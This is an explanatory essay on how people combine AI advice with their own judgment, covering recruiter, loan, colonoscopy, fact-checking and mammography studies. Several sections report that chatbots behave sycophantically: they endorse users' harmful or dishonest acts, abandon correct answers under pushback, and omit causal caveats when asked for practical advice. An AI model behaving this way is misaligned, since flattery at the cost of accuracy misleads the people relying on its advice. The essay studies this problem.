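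Copying the AI is a sensible choice for the recruiter because she benefits overall. Her employer may not, because it gains nothing from the effort she saves and bears the consequences of bad hires. But this depends on careful reading being more accurate than the AI. If careful reading gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the AI would be more accurate, and the employer would also want her to copy it.

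Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications. They judged applicants' mathematical ability, and he could check their judgments against the applicants' scores on a standard test. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, which followed a practice phase. Its figures for recruiters with AI are his estimated effects added to the average for recruiters without it.

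| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. They were correct 75% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). They scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that combined correctness with confidence, but that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

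The recruiters overrode the 85% accurate AI in 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%, so "asleep at the wheel" does not quite describe them either. They were right only 74% of the time, whereas someone who copied the AI without reading anything would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters seem to have put in too little effort to override it well.

Most of the benefit of the weaker AI came from more experienced recruiters. With the perfect AI, they did worse than less experienced colleagues because they kept overriding it. Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may sometimes want a less accurate AI to keep people alert. His results hardly support that, since copying the 85%-accurate AI would have beaten every group except the one with the perfect AI.

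Other evidence also supports the link between reliability and inattention. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Fear of blame

A loan officer may read a file carefully, conclude that the system's recommendation is wrong and still follow it. If he overrides a recommendation to refuse a loan and the borrower defaults, his manager can ask why he ignored the warning. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* by adding a personal penalty for any mistake that a person makes by going against the system's advice.

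Without that cost, the officer should refuse when the probability of default is above

*c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂),

where *c*₁ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid and *c*₂ is the cost of lending to someone who defaults. With the earlier figures of $2,000 and $10,000, this cut-off is the bank's break-even risk of about 17%. If the system recommends refusal, the cut-off becomes

*c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ),

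where Δ is what the officer personally loses if he lends against the advice and the borrower defaults. If he would pay $8,000 to avoid that embarrassment, his cut-off falls to 10%.

Now suppose he has seen the queue in the shop. After taking both the queue and the recommendation into account, he correctly puts the risk of default at 13%. The bank could expect to earn

0.87 × $2,000 − 0.13 × $10,000 = $440

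from the loan. With the cost of blame included, it looks to the officer like

0.87 × $2,000 − 0.13 × $18,000 = −$600.

The officer follows the system's recommendation and refuses, so what he knew about the queue has no effect on the decision. His manager can see that he agreed with the system, but not that he had good reason to disagree.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations any recommendation is worse than none. The officer's case shows how a recommendation can do harm. If it raised his estimate of the risk only from 12% to 13%, he learned almost nothing from it, and he would have lent at either figure if he had nothing to fear. But once it was on file, lending became dangerous for him, so he turned down a good loan.

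The officer read the evidence correctly, so more time or better training in AI would not change his decision. To override the recommendation, he would need to know that his manager would judge him by what he knew at the time.

Fear of blame for a mistake can push a loan officer toward either lending or refusing, but it probably favors refusing. If he overrides a recommendation to refuse and the borrower defaults, his mistake is on record, whereas if he overrides a recommendation to lend, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. This fear matters most in uncertain cases, where he is most likely to be wrong whatever he decides.

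People may accept wrong recommendations because of loss aversion as well as fear of a manager's blame. They tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this leads to the same behavior if people treat the recommended choice as their starting point. As remedies, McLaughlin and Spiess consider having the system recommend the cautious option less often, or answer "don't know" in borderline cases so that people use their own knowledge.

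The paper is theoretical and does not measure how large the personal consequences are in any real job. It cites Albright's research on bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. That finding fits the model, although something other than fear of blame could also explain it.

### Lost skill

Anchoring, the wish to save effort and fear of blame can lead people to accept wrong recommendations on their first day with a new system. People lose their skills more slowly, but once they have, they are less able to notice when the system is wrong.

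The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI to help detect adenomas. The centers then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

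Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they started using AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If patients in the two periods were equally likely to have adenomas, doctors working without AI missed more of them after it was introduced than before.

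The study compared two periods, so other changes could have contributed. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that experienced doctors have built up over years. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to point things out, a habit they might drop after a few weeks without it. Following the same doctors after the AI is gone would help to show whether they had lost skill or become less vigilant.

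Lost skill also makes it harder to judge whether an AI is helping. Suppose a doctor found adenomas in 28% of patients before she started using an AI, and now finds them in 26% with it and 22% without it. A trial comparing her current work with and without the AI would show a gain of 4 percentage points, even though she finds adenomas in fewer patients than she did before she had it.

### Relying too little and too much at once

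Studies of advice often find that people give it too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward advice on average, when moving halfway would usually have been better. This is compatible with automation bias, because a person can under-rely on advice in general and still follow it when it is wrong.

The specialist in the earlier example would say 20% alone but sees an AI estimate of 40%. If she moves only 30% of the way toward it, her answer is 26%, which is above the 25% line. Her correct judgment is overturned even though she gave the AI less weight than equally good advice usually deserves.

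Dell'Acqua's averages imply that, out of every 100 recommendations from the AI that was 85% accurate, recruiters rejected roughly 18 of the 85 that were right and accepted roughly 7 of the 15 that were wrong. These figures are approximate because they come from adjusted estimates. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight and misjudged what it added to their own reading.

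Rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as following wrong advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Whether advice helps on average

Studies of wrong advice show what happens when an AI fails. To find out whether people are better off with the AI overall, researchers also have to include cases where it is right.

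*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

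In the typical experiment in this meta-analysis, AI advice improved people's decisions, but they would have gained more by leaving the decision to the AI when it performed better than they did. The experiments predate current AI systems, whose mistakes may be rarer but harder to catch.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, had teams assess whether published findings in quantitative social science were reproducible. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. In the earlier experiments, people who were better than the AI tended to gain from working with it. Brodeur and colleagues found no such gain, but a single demanding task is not enough to overturn an average across 106 experiments.

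## How conversational assistants shape the question and the answer

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, whereas an AI that reads X-rays gets the same image whatever the radiologist thinks. The chatbot's user supplies the facts, chooses the question and often reveals which answer she hopes for. The reply is fluent and comes with reasons, and if she doesn't like the answer, she can argue until it changes.

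Suppose the shop owner asks a chatbot about her $50,000 loan before she goes to the bank. She writes that sales have risen since she started baking in the mornings, so she plans to borrow for a bigger oven, and she asks for help making the case. She doesn't mention that her largest customer may be about to leave.

### Facts the user leaves out

The baker has a reason to hide the customer's plans from the bank but not from the chatbot. Still, she may not mention them to the chatbot because she doesn't see what they have to do with ovens. A good loan officer would ask who buys her bread. A chatbot can ask too, but if it answers without asking, its advice may suit only a shop whose customers are staying.

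The best measure of this loss comes from an Oxford-led randomized trial with 1,298 members of the public (Bean et al., 2026), which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarizes. Language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

People using the chatbots therefore scored more than 60 percentage points lower than the models did alone. Some of this gap can arise when a user omits a symptom, and some when the reply lists several conditions and the user settles on the wrong one. Because the gap compares people with the models, it doesn't show whether a chatbot left them better or worse off than having none.

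*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* focuses on the relevant information that patients may leave out when they describe their problem to a chatbot, which it calls the preformulation gap. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which means asking about things the patient didn't think to mention. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that waits for a complete description leaves patients to work out for themselves what to mention.

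One study reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies when researchers gave it cases written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes the interpretation of that figure. Across five recent models and 17 scenarios, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher when messages were written as a patient would write them than when they followed the original study's rigid format. Forcing the model to choose A, B, C or D was a strong cause of failure in some cases.

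A follow-up tested six models on all 60 of the original study's released cases, using four formats. It found that the format affects the score, but it did not support the simple claim that natural conversation fixes the problem. Every format contained the same facts, so the follow-up can't show what happens when a frightened patient forgets one.

A missing fact doesn't always matter. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a test of how much a recommendation depends on what the user happened to say. The researchers ask the model to choose between two options several times, then reorder or reword the options, then add plausible details, and finally move the decision to a related setting. A recommendation that stays the same after rewording but reverses when details are added has only "conditional warrant".

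The advice to buy the oven would probably fall into this category if it changed once the shop owner mentioned her customer. She couldn't have learned this by asking the chatbot how sure it was, because a model's stated confidence can be high even when one more detail would reverse its recommendation. A recommendation can also pass the tests and still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time. But Vardi and Sedoc found that independent people tended to agree more on the choice when a recommendation passed more of these tests. The relationship was statistically significant for six of the seven models.

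### Questions that suggest their answer

The shop owner asked how to justify the loan rather than whether to take it. People do something similar with search engines. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research in which people searched for "caffeine health risks" when they could have searched for caffeine's health effects. They got results skewed toward risks and didn't notice that their own wording was the cause.

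Chatbot users can also state their own opinion, which can lead the model to agree with their mistakes. In a 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths cite, adding a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. In another 2025 study, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Newer models may perform differently on these tests.

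In the message, the shop owner also assumes that morning baking caused the rise in sales. Sales may instead have risen because a competitor closed or an office opened across the street. If so, a bigger oven won't bring in more customers.

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether chatbots point out when a correlation doesn't justify a causal claim. He wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with such a correlation. Four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in two settings, one that called for academic scrutiny and one that asked for practical advice. Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it withheld the causal claim and explained why, for example by noting the lack of a comparison group.

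| Request | Replies that kept causal caution, by model |
|---|---|
| Academic scrutiny | 91.7–100% |
| Practical advice | 6.7–18.3% |
| Practical advice, then a request to reconsider the causal relationship | 71.4–100% |

When the practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one of 200 replies still included the caveat. The models could evidently produce it, since a single follow-up sentence usually restored it. But that sentence points the model to the problem, and a shop owner who knew to ask about causes would already be close to spotting it herself.

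The academic prompts were also closer to requests for caveats, so some of the difference is unsurprising. A consultant writing a pitch leaves out doubts that a referee would raise. But the shop owner thinks she is getting advice, and she may take the lack of a warning to mean there is nothing to warn about. Okumura didn't test whether the missing caveats changed anyone's decision.

### Answers fitted to the user's view

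An assistant is sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. Training may be part of the cause, because developers tune models toward replies that people rate highly, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that match their expectations.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

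A third test used statements about harmful or dishonest acts. The models endorsed the act in 47% of their clear replies, but for the median model only 1,432 of 6,560 replies were clear enough to count. This implies explicit endorsement in roughly a tenth of all cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on conflicts between people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one AI reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The AI either endorsed the participant's behavior or disapproved of it.

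| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences between the two kinds of AI, measured on seven-point scales. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsing ones. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label as human or AI significantly altered these effects, although participants trusted a supposed human more.

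Sycophancy can be hard to spot because it rarely sounds like flattery. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Users can distrust an assistant for disagreeing with them, even when it is right. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of 24 novices working on machine-learning problems, one participant told a less sycophantic chatbot that a model wasn't overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere). The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the participant kept the mistaken theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

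The main weakness of the conflict experiments is that they compare a flattering AI with a critical one. An AI that tells people they behaved badly should make them feel less in the right, so the gap between the two groups may come as much from the criticism as from the flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make the related objection that the experiments don't show how either AI compares with no AI at all.

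*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the conflict experiments, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't lead them to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Blame and perspective-taking aren't quite the same outcomes as willingness to apologize, and Cheng and colleagues had avoided a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval, which would shrink any difference. Still, the result suggests that the large effects in the table overstate what an ordinary agreeable chatbot adds.

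Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated use by following 1,364 people for three weeks, some with no AI and the rest with one of three kinds. People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those with the neutral AI, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people, and they were no more certain of their views than the neutral group.

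The right amount of agreement also depends on what the assistant is being used for. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the conflict study in a July 2026 letter to *Science* (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. The shop owner might reasonably want an editor's loyalty when she polishes her application, but she needs something else when she is deciding whether to apply.

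### Why agreement feels like evidence

Every statement in a sycophantic answer can be true. Suppose the shop owner thinks there is a 50% chance that bigger ovens are a good investment for shops like hers. If they are, 80% of the shops that bought bigger ovens grew, and if they aren't, 40% did. The chatbot tells her about three shops that bought a bigger oven and grew.

If the three examples were a random sample, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 89%, because three successes in a row are (0.8 ÷ 0.4)³ = 8 times as likely if ovens are a good investment as if they are not. But if the chatbot picked the examples to match what she had said, she would have heard the same stories whether or not ovens are a good investment, and her estimate should stay at 50%. Raising it would count her own opinion twice, an error similar to correlation neglect.

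Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. They assume that users follow Bayes' rule but wrongly believe that the chatbot's examples reflect the world, when it actually generates them as if the user's stated belief were true. Averaged over users, the result is

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀),

where *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is what users knew at the start and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. As a group, they learn nothing.

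Individual users' estimates still change, even though the average does not. If the initial evidence supports a 60% chance that ovens are a good investment, 60 of 100 owners in the model tell the chatbot that they are, and 40 tell it that they aren't. After each owner sees one example, with the same success rates as before, the average estimate rises to 67% in the first group and falls to 50% in the second. The average for all 100 is still 60%. With more examples, owners in both groups would become more confident in what they first told the chatbot.

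To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people guess a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people would first guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, said how likely it was to be correct and got another example from an AI based on GPT-5.1.

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
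|---|---|---|
| At random among sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the AI had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and 94% of them ended up with the wrong rule. Participants who used a version told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent did no worse, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This fits the idea that the choice of examples matters more than praise.

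The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. The difference in discovery between people shown examples that contradicted their guesses and people shown examples that fit them could be chance, and the comparison with random examples was exploratory. More people in the random group also quit before giving a final confidence rating. The task was a short number game in which participants had no other source of information, whereas the shop owner could phone another baker.

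### Being persuaded and being misled

An adviser who changes someone's mind has persuaded them, but has misled them only if the new view is less justified than the old one. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories, so the participants were persuaded but hardly misled.

Sycophancy can do harm without changing anyone's mind. If the shop owner already planned to borrow, the chatbot's agreement may keep her from having second thoughts or calling her accountant. To detect this harm, a study has to compare people who consulted a chatbot with people who didn't.

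Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, which included forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill, investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to support their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

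The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still moved people away from that leaning. Without AI, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

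People who want different things should choose differently, so closer agreement isn't always an improvement. But on tasks with a correct answer, errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Even an agreeable assistant mentions some things the user hasn't considered, and the user is most likely to have missed the arguments against the option she leans toward.

The size of the narrowing depends on how Conlon and Schwardmann treat three yes-or-no decisions, where any added randomness reduces the difference between the groups. When they used participants' certainty about those decisions instead of the decisions themselves, the narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

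With the more sycophantic assistant, 77.3% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap hardly narrowed. That assistant appeared to reduce errors less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their answers.

Whether companies will make assistants more sycophantic depends partly on what users want, and the evidence conflicts. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled assistants on personal matters, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found a more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The results may differ because people want more sympathy about a quarrel than about a tax bill. The ordinary assistant was also already agreeable, so people may like some agreement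 but not a lot.

Consulting the assistant was also easier in the experiment than it usually is. Participants received a prewritten first message describing the task and their leaning, which they could send unchanged. They had already answered comprehension questions about the task, and most of the relevant facts were on the screen. In the medical trial, people did far worse with the models than the models did alone. The shop owner has to write her own first message, and nobody has told her to mention her largest customer.

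## Dividing cases between people and AI

People are often bad at combining an AI's judgment with their own, so an organization can sometimes make better decisions by keeping the two separate. Under selective automation, the AI decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. The organization can also choose whether to show people the AI's exact probability, a rougher signal or nothing from the AI.

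A bank, for example, could automate decisions on the loan applications its software predicts with high confidence and send the rest to the loan officer. To choose the confidence cutoff, the bank has to find out how well the officer handles each kind of application with the software's help.

### Comparing the person with the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) develops a method for dividing cases between people and AI. It applies to yes-or-no questions for which an AI gives a probability *x* that the answer is yes. The probability must be calibrated, meaning, for example, that the answer is yes in about 70% of the cases where the AI gives a probability of 70%.

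An AI that decides alone answers yes if *x* is above 0.5 and no if it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. Agarwal and colleagues use *V*(*x*) for the share of cases a person gets right after seeing *x*. Each case goes to whichever does better at that value of *x*. The figures in this table are invented.

| AI's probability | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
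|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 88% | AI |
| 0.60 | 60% | 72% | Person |

At 0.95, the person sometimes overrides the AI when she shouldn't. At 0.60, the AI is not much better than a coin toss, and what she knows or can look up is more useful. If half of all cases are of each kind, the AI alone gets 77.5% right, and the person with its help gets 80%. Letting the AI decide the 0.95 cases and the person decide the 0.60 cases gets 83.5% right.

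As in Amin and colleagues' model, automation improves accuracy only because people make mistakes when they use advice. To measure *V*(*x*), an organization shows people the AI's probabilities and counts how often they are right at each probability. It doesn't need to know whether their mistakes come from overconfidence, double counting or haste, because the count already includes the effects of all three.

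A bank would measure results in money rather than correct answers. With the earlier figures, a loan that software approves automatically at a 5% default risk earns an expected $1,400. The officer's visit to the shop can add the most value when the default risk is near the break-even point of about 17%.

The method also predicts how well people would do under untested designs, assuming that their accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, not on its wording or the mix of cases behind it. For example, people told "70%" should be equally accurate whether the AI gave every case 70% or gave half of them 50% and the other half 90%.

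This assumption fails if the person and the AI have exactly the same information. Suppose the person is told only that half the answers are yes ("50%"), whether the AI is certain about every case or can't tell at all. If the AI is certain, she can also see which answers are yes, so she gets them all right. If the AI can't tell, neither can she, and she gets half of them right.

### The fact-checking experiment

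Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements in the database were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, and they could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They earned more for accurate answers.

The fact-checkers mentioned earlier, who overrated their own information, were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). But they were right about different statements than the AI was. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than the AI alone. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

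In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five policies. The table compares the accuracy Agarwal and colleagues predicted from the first stage with the accuracy they measured in the second.

| Does the AI decide confident cases? | What people see when they decide | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
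| Yes | No probability for the individual statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| No | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No | One of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No | No probability for the individual statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, but two of the errors were larger than chance would usually produce. Participants did slightly worse than predicted when they decided everything with the AI's probability, and slightly better than predicted without it. Agarwal and colleagues think the second error arose because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people, which the method's assumption ignores. Neither error changed the conclusion about which policies worked best.

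Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over letting people decide every case with the AI's help. Having people decide the uncertain cases also helped, since the combination was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. But once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Those probabilities all lay between 33% and 69%, so they gave people little information.

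Dividing the cases also saved time. Participants who judged every statement themselves, with the AI's probability shown, spent an average of 45 seconds on each. When the AI decided some of the statements, the average across all statements fell to 20 seconds if people saw the probability and 16 if they didn't, partly because the policy that didn't show the probability automated more statements.

A more elaborate design would ask people for their own probabilities and use software to combine them with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly more than the 74.9% they got by dividing the cases.

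### What changes when the AI improves

*V*(*x*) describes people, so the same measurements can be used for a new AI as long as people respond to a given probability in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues used them to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web. They based the estimates on a sample of 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above.

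| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would add less than half a percentage point to accuracy, down from more than 2 points. On most of those statements, they would be only slightly better than the AI. With GPT-4o, giving people every decision does slightly better than using the AI alone, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it would do 3.4 points worse.

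These are calculations, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the newer model. Its true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because when Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the database, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### When a rougher signal works better

In the fact-checking experiment, people who decided every case themselves did about as well with three levels as with exact probabilities. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening* that less detail can even be better. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real loan applications. Some saw an AI's exact score for the applicant, some saw only whether the score was above a threshold, and some had no AI.

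Specialists who learned only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and they decided about 7% faster. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI. Messages based on cut-offs of 30% or 70% didn't work as well.

Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying on time, so approval is the better choice. A specialist who sees "55%" but has a bad feeling about the application may refuse it. If she sees only "above 50%", which also covers applicants at 90%, she may assume the chance is about 75% and approve it.

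This helps her only if her bad feeling has no predictive value. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the specialists' own impressions didn't help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known. Departing from the AI's verdict was a mistake on average, so a message that discouraged specialists from doing it made them more accurate.

The fact-checkers could search the web, so they knew things that the AI didn't. They were sometimes right to override it, and the exact probability helped them judge when. Similarly, a loan officer who has seen a queue outside a shop should give the queue more weight if the software puts the chance of repayment at 55% than if it puts it at 5%. If the software showed only "above 50%", he couldn't tell 55% from 95%.

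A further calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. When they changed the goal from accurate decisions to getting people to follow the AI, a two-level signal became the best design. But the two experiments also used different tasks and participants, so comparing them is not a clean test of the explanation.

If people know nothing that the AI doesn't, automation would be more accurate than any form of advice. The simplified message closed about 40% of the gap between specialists' performance with the exact score and that of an ideal user, while letting the AI decide would have closed all of it. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their method for organizations where a person has to make the final decision.

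### Advice that allows for people's responses

Computer scientists study how to divide cases between people and AI under the names "algorithmic triage" and "learning to defer." In a typical version, a program uses past cases to learn which kinds the AI tends to get right and which kinds unaided people tend to get right. It then gives people the cases they are more likely than the AI to get right.

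The weakness of this approach is that people may behave differently once the system is in place. Someone who receives only the doubtful cases knows they are doubtful, and someone who sees a signal from the AI will use it. In the fact-checking experiment, unaided people correctly judged 61% of the statements that the AI classified as probably false, compared with 73% when people were shown the AI's signal. A designer who relied on the first figure would underestimate how accurate people are with the AI's help.

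*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested advice designed around how people respond to it. In the online experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A rational person who knew only the job, or only the personality type, could make 76% of the decisions correctly.

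| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best decision for all applicants of that personality type | 76.2% |
| Best decision for sales and communications applicants of that type | 81.6% |
| Best decision for all applicants, but no advice on some types | 78.8% |
| Best decision for sales and communications applicants, but no advice on some types | 80.1% |

The most accurate algorithm did not produce the best decisions, as the applicants with personality type E show. At least half of them were good, but only because the engineers among them were, so the most accurate algorithm recommended hiring them all. The algorithm designed for sales and communications recommended rejecting them all. That advice was wrong for the engineers, but participants knew that engineers were always good and could override it. For sales and communications, where participants needed help, it was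 better advice than the most accurate algorithm gave.

Real participants did no better with the last design in the table than with the simpler advice in the third row, perhaps because they found it harder to work out what a missing recommendation meant. In theory, the last design was the best, and a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions with it.

Unlike most managers, participants also saw a chart of how job and personality determined ability, and an explanation of the algorithm. The designers knew exactly what participants knew, which an employer rarely does. When designers lack that knowledge, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on the mistakes that people make without help. They assume that people are more willing to take advice where they decide badly, but the overconfident fact-checkers show that this isn't always true.

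### What happened in breast cancer screening

The largest field tests of dividing cases between people and AI come from breast cancer screening. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the great majority of women screened have no cancer.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A person still read every mammogram, and the AI decided only whether a second person read it too.

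According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by one radiologist. That averages about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which is consistent with the reported 44% fall in reading workload.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. The detection figures in the table's first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

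| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

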